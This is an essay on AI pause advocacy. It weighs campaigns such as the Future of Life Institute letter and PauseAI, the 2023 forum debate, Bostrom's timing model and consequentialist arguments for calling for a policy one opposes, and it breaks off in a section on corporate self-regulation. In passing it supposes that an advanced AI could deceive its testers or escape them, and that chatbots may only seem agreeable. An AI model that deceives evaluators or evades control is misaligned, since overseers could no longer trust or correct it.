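# Whether calling for a pause on AI development can be good even if a pause would be bad

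## What does a call for an AI pause ask for, and why might the pause itself do harm?

A pause on AI development would halt the training of AI models more capable than today's, either for a set time or until some condition is met. Since 2023, campaigners have asked companies and governments for a pause through open letters, petitions, protests and lobbying. Most of them fear existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. But some people who share this fear expect that a pause would leave the world in more danger than steady progress would.

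Suppose a colleague asks one of these people to sign an open letter demanding a pause. If the letter's only possible effect were to bring about a pause, the answer would be no. But a letter with thousands of signatures also gets into the newspapers. Company managers may fear or resent it, and politicians learn that many experts are alarmed. Most of that happens whether or not anyone stops training models, so the harm a pause would do does not settle whether to sign. It still matters a good deal which pause the letter demands and what harm the person expects from it, because people use the word "pause" for policies that have little in common.

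### What campaigners have asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, made the idea of a pause famous with its letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023). The letter called on the developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the main developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, the companies and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols that would make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The institute's page shows 31,810 signatures.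 The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* lists Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signatories.

The demand was narrow. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not object to AI research in general or to products already on the market, and that only a very small pool of developers would have to stop anything. It also conceded that the regulatory steps on its list would take longer than six months, and hoped that the letter and the proposed pause would "help channel the political will" for them. So even the institute hoped the call would achieve something besides the pause.

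Later campaigns asked for more. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposed a treaty for every member of the United Nations to sign, with an international agency to approve large training runs. Unless somebody could guarantee its safety, the treaty would ban training any general AI model that has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, or is expected to be more capable than GPT-4. If nobody ever finds a way to give that guarantee, the group added, nobody should ever train such models. In PauseAI (2025), the headline demand no longer mentioned GPT-4 and was for a "temporary pause" on the most powerful general systems. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* uses "pause" to mean an international ban on creating superintelligence, that is, AI far more capable than people.

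The Future of Life Institute moved the same way with its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 134,000 signatures. It calls for prohibiting superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for a global ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. In July 2026, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta petitioned for a slowdown, according to Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026). Their request is closer to what companies now call pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) covered another round of calls in November.

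### The 2023 debate and the kinds of pause

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good, held a debate on pausing AI development. Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism had recruited eleven participants to discuss the value of advocating for a pause, but most of them wrote about the value of the pause itself. One reader of the announcement complained that nobody was asking whether a campaign for a pause might do good, counting all of the campaign's effects.

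The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote the debate's closing summary, distinguished four kinds of pause and a fifth position, "no pause."

The 2023 letter asked for a simple pause, in which everybody stops immediately for six months or somewhat longer. The organisers could not find a participant willing to defend it, though several had signed the letter. Why they signed is a question about honesty, which a later section discusses. Alexander thought the pause might change nothing, since companies would probably need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway.

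A surgical pause comes just before AI becomes dangerous and lasts about as long as the careful developers' lead over their rivals. Its supporters want to use a limited amount of delay when it would improve safety the most. But perhaps nobody will know when that time has come, or how long the lead is.

In a regulatory pause, developers stop until governments have set up an agency that can test new models and refuse to approve them. Under a total stop, nobody trains more capable systems. Its supporters want this because they think an advanced AI could deceive the agency's testers or escape from them.

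Two other distinctions are independent of Alexander's. One is between an unconditional pause, which begins at once, and a conditional pause, which begins only when a stated trigger is met, such as a model failing a test for dangerous abilities. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four versions of a conditional pause. In the loosest, developers stop voluntarily under public pressure. In the other three, they agree among themselves to stop, hire a single auditor whose tests bind them all, or obey a law that requires both the tests and the halt. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign organisation, announced a similar treaty in *New AI safety treaty paper out* (2025), under which development would halt when government safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable. PauseAI's demand is unconditional in this sense, because it sets a condition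 for ending the pause but none for starting it.

A pause may also be unilateral, where one company or country stops while its rivals continue, or coordinated, where rivals agree to stop together and can check on one another. Much of the 2023 debate confused the two. Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) against a pause that some Western governments impose while others carry on. David Manheim, another participant, called this a straw man. Manheim wanted monitoring of computing power and negotiations first, then a moratorium under international rules, rather than an immediate pause. Holly Elmore, who was leading protests outside Meta's San Francisco office, likewise told Alexander that people like her mostly wanted a long pause, lasting until alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers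 intend) or regulation had succeeded.

Belrose reasonably answered that advocates may ask for a global treaty but cannot assume their campaign will produce one. Belrose argued for judging the pause that real governments would probably enact, and expected it to be partial and badly designed. Belrose's concern holds even though Manheim was correct that few people wanted the policy under attack, because people sometimes get policies they did not want.

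### Why people worried about AI think a pause could do harm

The best-known argument concerns compute overhang, meaning computing power that builds up unused during a pause and allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. Chip makers would keep improving their chips even if AI companies stopped training larger models. The amount of computing that a given sum buys doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. Belrose calculated that, at that rate, the same money would buy sixteen times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. Developers would then train far stronger models almost at once. This would be worse than gradual progress because it would skip the intermediate versions, and people make complicated systems safe by using each version and correcting its faults before a slightly stronger one arrives.

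The size of the jump depends heavily on the length of the pause. At the same rate of improvement, chips would get about 15 per cent better in six months, so the argument is weak against the literal demand of the 2023 letter but strong against a pause of a decade. (Stockpiled chips and unpublished research would add to the jump in either case.) Advocates reply that governments can lift a pause in stages. Belrose doubted that politicians would manage a careful phase-out, and pointed out that even with one, the computing power available to developers would grow faster than it would have without a pause. The other reply is to slow hardware progress too. PauseAI suggests limiting advances in chip design and manufacture and the publication of more efficient training methods, though as a longer-term policy rather than part of its core demand. That would shrink the overhang but require a much larger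 intervention.

A pause could also give less careful developers the lead, because the companies most worried about safety are the most likely to comply. If only some countries take part, Belrose expected the least cautious researchers to move to the others or work for them remotely, and governments outside the agreement to use the opportunity to catch up. The Future of Life Institute answered that six months is too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody wins by being first to build a system they cannot control. For longer pauses, the standard answer is coordination. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* concedes that national pauses might fail for this reason and proposes a treaty. Alexander added that countries can negotiate a treaty and decline to sign it unless enough of their rivals do, so they can attempt one without losing their lead.

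The outcome then depends on whether a treaty can hold. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) argues for one but acknowledges that compliance would be hard to verify, since inspectors would have to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a 2026 post by an advocate who had grown warier, reports a bleaker view from a contributor to the research group Anima Labs. The contributor argued that a state that cheats on a nuclear treaty gains little until it shows its weapons, whereas a state or company that cheats on an AI treaty can profit from the model in secret every day. They expected somebody to defect from such an agreement within three or four years at most. This estimate is one person's guess from an informal chat, but the difference between weapons and AI is real, and advocates who cite arms control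 need an answer to it.

A pause might also hold back safety research, because researchers can only study models that exist. Belrose argued that before 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on, and spent years on theory that turned out to be of little use or misleading. Belrose feared that a pause would return the field to that position. Other participants thought the early theory had got some important things right, and that chatbots' good behaviour might show only that the models had learned to seem agreeable. A few alignment researchers told Alexander they still had enough work to do on GPT-4. Belrose's argument is also weaker now, because it assumed a pause at GPT-4, and the models of late 2026 are so much stronger that a pause today would leave plenty to study. Researchers still can't test a system that nobody has built, but that is a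 reason to pause later, and not obviously a reason never to pause.

Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, worried less about a short pause than about one that never ends. He put the chance at between 10 and 50 per cent that society would impose restrictions with no fixed end date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Some moratoria do end, such as the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which scientists later lifted and which the Future of Life Institute also cites. But Germany's three-month halt to nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 became part of a full phase-out, and the 1958 halt to nuclear tests above ground became a treaty in 1963. Barnett expected an AI pause to become lasting too, for two reasons. Nobody has a method for proving that a new model is safe, so a government that waits for proof may wait for decades. And the longer a pause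 lasts, the more frightening it is to end, because people can foresee the jump in capabilities that overhang would cause.

Many advocates do not see the possibility of a permanent pause as an objection. Manheim wanted permanent restrictions on systems that have not been rigorously shown to be safe, and PauseAI accepts that the wait may never end. They would consider a permanent ban on unsafe superintelligence a success. Barnett argued that the world would lose a great deal under such a ban, including cures for disease and much wealth, and thought the evidence for catastrophe too weak to justify the loss.

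Barnett's other concern was enforcement. In 2023 a training run of 10^24 operations, which Barnett thought might eventually be enough for human-level AI, cost about a million dollars, and the price was falling. Better methods also reduce the computing needed. One estimate for image-recognition systems found that the amount required for a given performance halved every nine months. Inspectors can watch a few huge data centres, but if a dangerous model needs only a roomful of machines, and later a single one, they have to watch everybody. Barnett doubted that anything short of a global police state could keep a ban going for more than a few decades. Advocates answer that the world controls nuclear and chemical weapons without a world tyranny, that large data centres are conspicuous, and that very few firms make the chips. These replies hold for the next several years but get weaker as training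 gets cheaper. Zach Stein-Perlman, another participant, argued that most states would end the pause rather than live under total surveillance. On that view, the enforcement problem is likely to lead to the collapse of a long pause, which would also be bad, rather than to tyranny.

What these arguments imply about a pause depends mostly on how dangerous one thinks AI would be without one. In the discussion under the essay, Belrose put the existential risk from a technical failure of alignment at 1 to 2 per cent, and the chance of tyranny if the world succeeded in enforcing a global pause at 30 to 40 per cent. On those estimates, almost any global pause looks terrible. Alexander, who put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent, read the same arguments and was willing to try a regulatory or surgical pause. Manheim concluded afterwards that the participants differed much more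 in their predictions than in their values.

### Bostrom on timing, and a list of harms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about AI, objects to most pauses on other grounds. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive if they care only about how long and how well they will live. While they wait, they keep dying of age and disease. Bostrom assumes a successful launch would cut death rates to those of a healthy twenty-year-old, raising the average person's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. In his model, a failed launch kills everyone, and safety research makes failure less likely each year. The best time to launch is when another year's drop in risk is no longer worth another year of ordinary deaths.

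In the simplest version, let p be the risk of catastrophe today, r the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best wait is

t = (1/r) × ln( p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ),

or no wait at all if the fraction after "ln" is less than one. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If the risk shrinks by a tenth each year, a starting risk of 5 per cent then justifies no delay, 20 per cent justifies about eight months, and 50 per cent a little over nine years.

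A fuller version divides the wait into the time before anyone can build such a system and the time between building it and releasing it widely. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can finally test it directly. In many of the scenarios, the best plan is therefore to move quickly until then and pause for some months or a few years before release. On this view, a pause now would produce less safety progress per month than a pause at that later stage. These conclusions depend on the paper's choice to count only people now alive. Bostrom showed in 2003 that if future generations count too, even very long delays could be justified by a small reduction in existential risk.

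Bostrom then turns from ideal timing to politics and lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or efforts to bring one about, could do harm. The list doesn't separate the two sources of harm, but nine of the harms require an actual pause, while five could result from a call for one alone.

| Harm on Bostrom's list | Comes from |
|---|---|
| The pause comes too early, seems pointless, and people are less willing to pause later | the pause |
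| Development continues elsewhere, underground or under less scrupulous developers | the pause |
| An exemption for national security moves AI work into the military | the pause |
| Parties to an international agreement cheat, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating | the pause |
| Recession and pessimism make people more hostile to one another | the pause |
| The world stays exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could have reduced | the pause |
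| The machinery of enforcement pushes society towards totalitarianism | the pause |
| Hardware and algorithms improve meanwhile, and progress jumps when the pause ends | the pause |
| A brief moratorium turns into a permanent ban | the pause |
| Governments respond with poor regulation that adds cost and no safety | the call |
| Nobody heeds the warning, no catastrophe follows, and those who gave it lose credibility | the call |
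| The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic value and sharpens rivalry between states | the call |
| Some campaigners turn to extremism, and opinion becomes too polarised for careful policy | the call |
| AI's supporters push back, companies close ranks, and safety researchers lose money and influence | the call |

The two causes are partly linked, because the way people call for a pause can affect how harmful it turns out to be. Bostrom thinks a government moratorium is likelier to become permanent if a mass movement against AI brings it about than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. The harm also depends on the kind of pause. Bostrom sees the most merit in a unilateral pause, in which the leading company spends its lead on extra precautions, because it needs no enforcement and ends by itself when a rival catches up. PauseAI regards the incentives for anyone to stop alone as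 too weak to rely on. Bostrom would partly agree, since he puts the current leader's advantage at a few months.

An advocate of a pause who answered Bostrom online complained that many of the entries on his list (cheating, loopholes, work going underground, overhang) describe a pause that fails, and so don't count against one that succeeds. This is a fair defence of a well-made treaty, but it doesn't help someone who has to guess what a campaign will lead to, because the result may be a failed pause. The same advocate said that companies were already uniting to play down the risk and that campaigners were not to blame. Bostrom's list can't settle this, because it gives possible mechanisms without evidence or estimates of how likely or large they are. A call for a pause could also have good side effects. Bostrom grants that a call that fails in its main aim could still bring in money for safety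 research, as a more acceptable alternative to pausing, or prompt the world to prepare more seriously.

### Three meanings of "a pause would be bad"

People who oppose a pause may mean that enacting one would do harm. Barnett says this of a long pause and Belrose of a global one. On this view, the more likely a campaign is to succeed, the more harm it can be expected to do, and calling for a pause is good only if its other effects outweigh that harm. Most letters and marches are not very likely to succeed, which reduces the expected harm.

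They may instead mean that a pause is impossible. If so, the pause itself can't harm anyone, and we only need to weigh the five harms in the lower part of the table against whatever good the campaign does. But people usually mean that a global, well-enforced pause is out of reach and that campaigners will get a national or poorly enforced one instead, which is a claim that the resulting pause would do harm. Belrose describes the opposition as "disjunctive", arguing that a worldwide pause that does what its advocates hope is unlikely and would be bad even if they got it.

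Or they may mean that the pause would come at the wrong time. Bostrom thinks this about an early pause, as does anyone who favours a surgical one. These people want a pause eventually, so they could sign a letter calling for a conditional pause with a well-chosen trigger without asking for anything they don't want. A letter calling for a halt today is a harder case, because it may get people used to an idea they will need later, or it may use up their patience with it.

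## How can a demand be worth making if meeting it would be bad?

A pause may be good or bad, and so may a call for one, and people in the AI debate have argued for at least three of the four combinations. Holly Elmore and other campaigners think that a pause would be good and that the public should demand one. Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, accepts that a pause may be good policy but objects to calling for one. Clare points out that people who block new housing rarely admit to opposing it. They ask for houses that are affordable and don't destroy the habitat of the local birds, which hardly anybody can disagree with. By the same reasoning, someone who wants AI to slow down would do better to ask for reasonable safety conditions than for a halt. Nora Belrose opposes both a pause and the campaign for one.

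That leaves the possibility that a pause would be bad but calling for one would be good. Some people who signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter without wanting its six-month halt may have believed this, but few have argued for it openly. The two judgments are compatible because one is about what happens if developers stop training models and the other is about what happens if somebody asks them to. If a pause would do harm, then the call has one possible harmful effect, but we still don't know how much likelier the call makes a pause, or what else the call does. Equally, if a campaign brought in a great deal of money for safety research, that would be no evidence that a pause was a good idea.

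A call for an AI pause can be worth making even if a pause would be bad, because a pause isn't the main thing the call can achieve. Most participants in the 2023 forum debate discussed the pause instead of the campaign. The two are easy to confuse because the main thing a campaign for something like a new bridge can achieve is the bridge, so the campaign is worth the trouble only if the bridge is.

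### Two arguments about the distinction

In a comment on Matthew Barnett's 2023 essay against indefinite pauses, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that most of the benefit of nudging the world towards a pause comes from effects other than making an indefinite pause more likely. He argued that even if an indefinite pause was the wrong goal, pushing for a pause in general didn't necessarily carry much risk of totalitarianism. Barnett found it odd to think that advocating something bad could be good, and wondered whether this was their real disagreement. He thought effective altruists shouldn't advocate bad things while expecting to fail and get some separate good thing instead. Stein-Perlman replied that this misdescribed the case, since an indefinite pause would normally be good, but added that "clearly sometimes advocacy for a bad thing can be good". Barnett agreed, and kept only the weaker claim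 that people should be "very suspicious" of arguments of this form.

A similar argument took place in late 2024, when someone on the same forum asked for criticisms of PauseAI. Many of the answers criticised the policy, saying that a pause was very unlikely, would bring fewer benefits than rules on testing and security, and would delay cures for disease. One participant complained that these critics were confusing a pause policy with a pause movement, and both with the organisation PauseAI. This person wrote that whether to give PauseAI money is a different question from whether it would be good to pause the most capable models tomorrow. Another participant thought the questions were connected, because people should fund PauseAI only if they believe that a pause is desirable and that PauseAI's methods are fairly likely to bring it about.

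That reply assumes that a donation to PauseAI can do good only by helping to bring about a pause. If it can do good in other ways, a donor doesn't have to think a pause desirable. For a donor who thinks a pause would be harmful, PauseAI is a better cause the less likely it is to achieve one, as long as its other effects stay the same. But the original complaint was only partly fair to the critics, because several of them had objected to the movement itself. One thought that protesters who chant that company heads are reckless make everybody worried about AI look unserious. Another warned that protests might lead the companies' side, which is richer and better connected, to work harder to shape regulation for its own benefit. These objections would count against calling for a pause even if a pause were an excellent idea.

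### Judging the call by its own effects

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, noticed long ago that recommending an act and doing it have different results. Sidgwick wrote in *Methods of Ethics* that it may be right to do something, and to recommend it privately, when it would be wrong "to advocate openly". Our case is the reverse, a bad act that it would be good to advocate. His remarks on rebellion are closer to it. People commonly think that rebellion is sometimes necessary, but also that governments should always resist it and punish the leaders if it fails, because otherwise people would rebel without good cause. Sidgwick concluded that a society may benefit from containing two contradictory opinions about whether an act is right.

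Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, gives an example of how it can be useful to praise a harmful act. Someone jumps into a river near Berchtesgaden in 1938 and saves a drowning man, who turns out to be Adolf Hitler. By Smart's standard the rescue was wrong because of its consequences. Smart would still praise the rescuer, because praise encourages people to be brave and kind, and the next person rescued may be Winston Churchill.

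*Global Consequentialism* (Pettit and Smith, 2000) generalises the idea. In a passage that Ord (2008) quotes in *How to be a consequentialist about everything*, it defines the right thing of any kind as the one that produces the most value. The right act is the act with more value than any alternative, and the right set of rules is the set that it would be most valuable for people to have internalised. A global consequentialist judges both acts and rules directly by their own results, whereas a rule consequentialist judges only the rules that way and calls an act right if it complies with the best rules. A global consequentialist would therefore assess a pause as a policy and signing a letter as an act, and wouldn't infer either judgment from the other.

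Ord adds a refinement that fits this case well. As the philosopher Shelly Kagan pointed out, a rule does nothing by itself. It has effects only when people teach it, accept it, mock it or flout it. Ord therefore assesses each thing in a stated role. The best motives for Jane to have may differ from the best motives for Jane to aspire to, or for somebody else to instil in her. A pause, likewise, might have one value as a law that three countries obey, another as a demand on a placard, and a third as a clause in a draft treaty that nobody signs. (Pettit and Smith would probably prefer to say that we are judging the demanding and not the pause, but for this question it comes to the same thing.)

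Someone who thinks it's wrong to ask for something you don't want, whatever the results, will reject this approach. That objection comes up later, in the discussion of honesty.

### Kavka's paradox of deterrence

Nuclear deterrence is a closer parallel than Smart's rescuer, because the benefit comes from the prospect of something everyone hopes will never happen. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagines a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. A bluff would probably fail, since leaks or spies might expose it, so the country has to really intend to retaliate. But if the attack came, retaliating would clearly be wrong, because it would kill many millions of innocent people and the fallout might kill everyone else.

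Kavka defines such cases by four conditions. First, the defender probably has to intend to retaliate in order to prevent a terrible and unjust attack. Second, that intention would very probably prevent the attack. Third, retaliating would cause very great harm, but roughly no more than the attack would. Fourth, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate if the attack took place.

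Kavka argues that in this situation it is right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. This contradicts what he calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle: "To intend to do what one knows to be wrong is itself wrong." Most people accept the principle, and it normally works because the only important effects of an intention come from acting on it. But an intention to retaliate also changes what the enemy does, whether or not anybody acts on it. Kavka calls effects of this kind "autonomous effects". He thinks that with so many lives at stake, they decide whether forming the intention is right.

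A call for a pause also has autonomous effects, in newspapers, companies and parliaments. But the analogy fails at several points. Kavka's defender would carry out the retaliation, whereas governments and companies would carry out a pause, which makes the campaigner's position easier. Kavka's other two paradoxes are that a rational and good person cannot form the intention to retaliate, knowing how strong the reasons against acting on it would be, and that such a person may therefore be right to try to corrupt themselves until they can. Campaigners don't have to corrupt themselves to call for a pause, because they don't have to intend to do anything harmful later.

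On the other hand, the defender can still hold back if deterrence fails, but the campaigner cannot call off a pause once a government has decided on one. Kavka describes a similar loss of control, in which a defender makes a threat more believable by handing retaliation over to people who are eager to punish, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. A campaigner who privately fears a pause but recruits thousands of people who want one gives up control in much the same way.

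A call for an immediate pause also differs from deterrence in what happens when it succeeds. If an intention to retaliate deters an attack, nobody has to decide whether to retaliate. But if a call for an immediate pause leads companies to spend more on safety, a government may still order the pause, perhaps encouraged by the campaign's progress. A call for a conditional pause is more like deterrence, because companies can avoid the pause by avoiding the trigger, much as an enemy can avoid retaliation by not attacking.

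The philosopher David Lewis, who sides with Kavka in *Devil's Bargains*, warned against assuming that every case of deterrence is paradoxical. Calls for a pause probably don't meet Kavka's conditions, since nobody can claim that an open letter would very probably prevent a catastrophe. Kavka's argument shows that it can be good to call for something bad, but judging any actual call requires estimating its effects.

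### Adding up the effects

Suppose a call makes a pause likelier by p, and the pause would do harm H. The call also makes some real improvement in safety likelier by q, through routes other than a pause, and the improvement would be worth G. Finally, it makes backlash (opposition that the call itself provokes) likelier by b, at a cost of B. The call does more good than harm if

q × G > p × H + b × B.

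The letters p, q and b stand for changes in probability. Somebody who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a pause whatever campaigners do should attribute to the call only what it adds to that chance. A campaign with almost no hope of success can still do damage, because it can make a pause two percentage points more likely even if a pause remains very unlikely.

Here is an example with invented numbers, in arbitrary units of value.

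| Possible effect | Value if it happens | Added chance | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause | −10 | 2 points | −0.20 |
| Real safety gains | +4 | 10 points | +0.40 |
| Backlash | −3 | 5 points | −0.15 |
| Net | | | +0.05 |

The call has a small net benefit, even though a pause would do more than twice as much harm as the safety gains would do good. But if the call raises the chance of backlash by ten percentage points instead of five, the net falls to −0.10. With the rest of the table unchanged, the benefit also disappears if the call raises the chance of a pause by 2.5 points instead of 2, a difference too small for anyone to predict for an open letter, or if the harm from a pause is 12.5 instead of 10.

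I think this is the best support for Barnett's suspicion, and it comes

 from Smart, who had no patience with following rules for their own sake. Smart nevertheless advised people to trust an ordinary moral rule over their own calculations when they are likely to be biased, as when an unhappily married man works out whether a divorce would be best for everyone and exaggerates his own misery. Campaigners who enjoy campaigning, or whose friends have all signed, are in a similar position. "Don't ask for what you would be sorry to get" is a decent rule of thumb, and a calculated benefit of 0.05 is too small and too uncertain to override it. A benefit ten times as large might be enough.

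A call that passes the test can still be the wrong one to make. On the usual consequentialist standard, as Ord states it, an act is right only if it leads to a better outcome than any available alternative, and the alternatives include calls for other things. Barnett pointed out to Stein-Perlman that it matters a good deal if better policies compete with a pause for attention. He was sympathetic to compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and to licences for deploying powerful systems. Critics of PauseAI suggested registers of models and chips, tests for dangerous abilities, and security standards. Suppose a letter asking for licences brought only half the safety gains in the table (0.20), but added nothing to the chance of a pause and caused a third of the backlash (0.05). Its net value would be 0.15, three times that of the call for a pause. One of PauseAI's defenders answered that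 none of these measures matter without at least a conditional pause for when a model crosses a red line. If so, the licences would be worth much less than I have supposed.

The expected effect of a single signature may also differ from that of a whole campaign. One name among thirty thousand changes each probability very little, and if it changes them all in proportion, its expected effect is just a smaller version of the campaign's. But the changes may not be proportional. Newspapers will write about a letter with a thousand signatures, while it might take millions of angry voters to get a pause into law, so up to some size a campaign could bring publicity with almost no added chance of a pause. Sidgwick observed that an army may break a bridge by marching over it, yet nobody would say that a single traveller tends to break it. He accepted that people may do what would be disastrous if everyone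 did it, such as remaining celibate, as long as they have good reason to expect few imitators. Someone who signs quietly can perhaps reason like this, but an organiser can't, because organisers try to get as many imitators as possible.

### When companies respond only to the threat

The table lists the safety gains and the added chance of a pause as separate numbers, but they may be linked. Perhaps companies improve their safety work only because a pause has become more likely and they hope to prevent one. If so, the campaigner can't increase the safety gains without also making a pause more likely.

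With the same invented numbers, each percentage point that the call adds to the chance of a pause adds 0.10 in expected harm. To offset this, the call must also make safety gains worth 4 at least 2.5 points more likely, and more if there is any backlash. In the table, it makes them five points more likely for each point added to the chance of a pause, which is enough. If it made them only two points more likely for each point, the campaign would gain 0.16 and lose 0.20 before counting backlash. A bigger campaign would increase the net loss, since gain and harm would grow together.

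How much companies concede for each percentage point added to the chance of a pause depends partly on what they stand to lose. A company that would lose $10 billion in a pause, and that cares only about money, should be willing to spend up to $200 million to remove a two-percentage-point risk of one. The public might get far more than $200 million worth of safety from this, because the company's losses in a pause have little to do with the harm to the world. But the company will spend the money only if doing so reduces the risk. If campaigners will demand a halt whatever it does, it has little reason to concede anything. And if one company's good behaviour protects the whole industry, each company may wait for the others to act. Where concessions do make a pause less likely, the harm should be calculated using only the added chance of a pause that remains after companies have made them.

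The first way out of the difficulty is that companies may overestimate the chance of a pause. Kavka notes that deterrence depends only on what the other side believes about the threat. If a call adds one percentage point to the real chance of a pause and managers think it has added five, they will make concessions suited to a five-point risk while the world bears a one-point risk. A later section looks at how companies have responded to such threats, but there are reasons not to rely on them overestimating the chance. Large companies employ lobbyists to find out what legislators are likely to do, and may well judge the chances better than campaigners can. Kavka's country worried that leaks would expose a bluff, and people who debate on a public forum whether to demand a pause they don't want are revealing that they don't want it. Managers who fear a pause may also spend money on fighting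 the campaign, so an exaggerated fear could increase the backlash as well as the concessions.

The demand can also improve safety in ways that don't depend on the threat of a pause. A student might read about an open letter and decide to work on AI safety, or a politician might ask an adviser for the first time what existential risk means. Neither has to believe that a pause is likely. If six of the ten points of safety gain in the table come about in these ways, they contribute 0.24, which alone exceeds the expected harm of the pause.

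If the gain doesn't depend on the threat, though, why demand a pause at all? A letter asking for safety research could reach the same student. But a demand for a halt is drastic, so it probably attracts attention that a request for research money never would, and it may provoke more backlash for the same reason. One forum participant thought that the 2023 letter had been a foot in the door, and that nobody was seriously proposing a pause that would expire after a fixed time.

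### A call for one policy can bring about another

The discussion so far has treated a pause as a single policy with a single downside. But campaigners can't count on getting the policy they ask for, as Belrose argued, and calling for a pause also makes a range of other policies more likely. Barnett warned that even if effective altruists ask for a temporary pause, people who fear for their jobs or like things as they are may take it over and keep it going. He also thought a government might bring about a pause without announcing one, by making its rules so strict that hardly anyone can comply. Companies in the United States can legally build nuclear power stations, for example, but the country's nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

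One critic of PauseAI worried instead about its allies. If campaigners ally with copyright lobbyists and everyone else who dislikes AI, they may get laws on image generators, which have little to do with existential risk, or rules that discourage independent research groups and leave the field to the largest companies. Another participant replied that people worried about existential risk may be too few to win anything alone, and that successful movements have usually built coalitions.

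To allow for this, we can replace the single term p × H with a sum over all the policies that the call makes more likely, multiplying each policy's added probability by its value. The sum can be positive or negative. Suppose someone values a well-enforced global pause at +20 and a badly enforced national one at −10. If the call makes the global pause 0.2 percentage points more likely and the national one 1.8 percentage points more likely, the expected values are +0.04 and −0.18. The total is −0.14, so the pauses that the call might produce are harmful on balance, even though this person wants a well-enforced global pause.

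Another opponent might think that the global pause would do a harm of 10, but that the likely substitute is a brief national pause that would do a harm of only 1. With the same added chances, the call's expected harm is 0.038, far below the 0.20 in the first example, because the government probably won't do what the letter asks.

### Opening talks without signing a treaty

Scott Alexander distinguishes more clearly between asking for a pause and getting one by pointing out that governments can negotiate a treaty without committing to sign it. People who call for talks are asking for a step towards a pause, and governments can still refuse to sign the treaty later.

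That later decision can be worth a lot. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that talks have a 30 per cent chance of producing a good treaty worth 5 and a 70 per cent chance of producing a bad one worth minus 10. A government that would sign either treaty can expect to lose 5.5, while one that would sign only the good treaty can expect to gain 1.5, less the cost of the talks.

Alexander allowed one exception. Starting negotiations might create so much political momentum that a government signs even a treaty rigged against it. In the example, talks stop being worthwhile if momentum gets more than about a fifth of the bad treaties signed. Alexander didn't expect this. He thought global treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or because they don't work, and that voters who dislike AI would stop supporting a ban when it began to interfere with their laptops. A treaty also needs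 several governments to agree, and any of them may refuse.

Momentum seems more dangerous within one country. Alexander said that people a hundred years ago would have been surprised to learn that California had effectively banned building houses. Barnett replied that some of them had feared that when the Supreme Court upheld zoning in 1926. Alexander still doubted that similar rules could hold back AI for decades, but admitted being surprised at how easily governments effectively ban things without trying to, by making them annoying.

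Campaigners face a further difficulty because the government decides whether to refuse the treaty, and it may disagree with them about which treaties are bad. It might reject one that takes away its military advantage and accept one that delays medical progress for everybody. Alexander's argument also works only if there is no momentum toward a deal, and a mass campaign can create that momentum, since people who marched to get the talks started may punish a government that walks away from them. An expert who privately advises a minister to open negotiations runs less of this risk but gets no publicity.

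## Does the threat of a pause make AI companies safer, or only make them look safer?

In the last section's calculation, safety gains counted in favour of calling for a pause. If companies respond only with glossy reports and new job titles, those gains disappear and the call does more harm than good. Whether the gains are real depends on how the pressure reaches a company and whose approval the company seeks.

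### How pressure reaches a company

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how much companies will concede to head off a harsh law. Companies first choose how much to cut their pollution voluntarily. The people who would benefit from a law then decide whether to organise and lobby for one, which takes time and money. If they do, they and the companies fight over what the law will require. Companies can avoid this fight by cutting pollution just enough that lobbying for a law is no longer worth the trouble.

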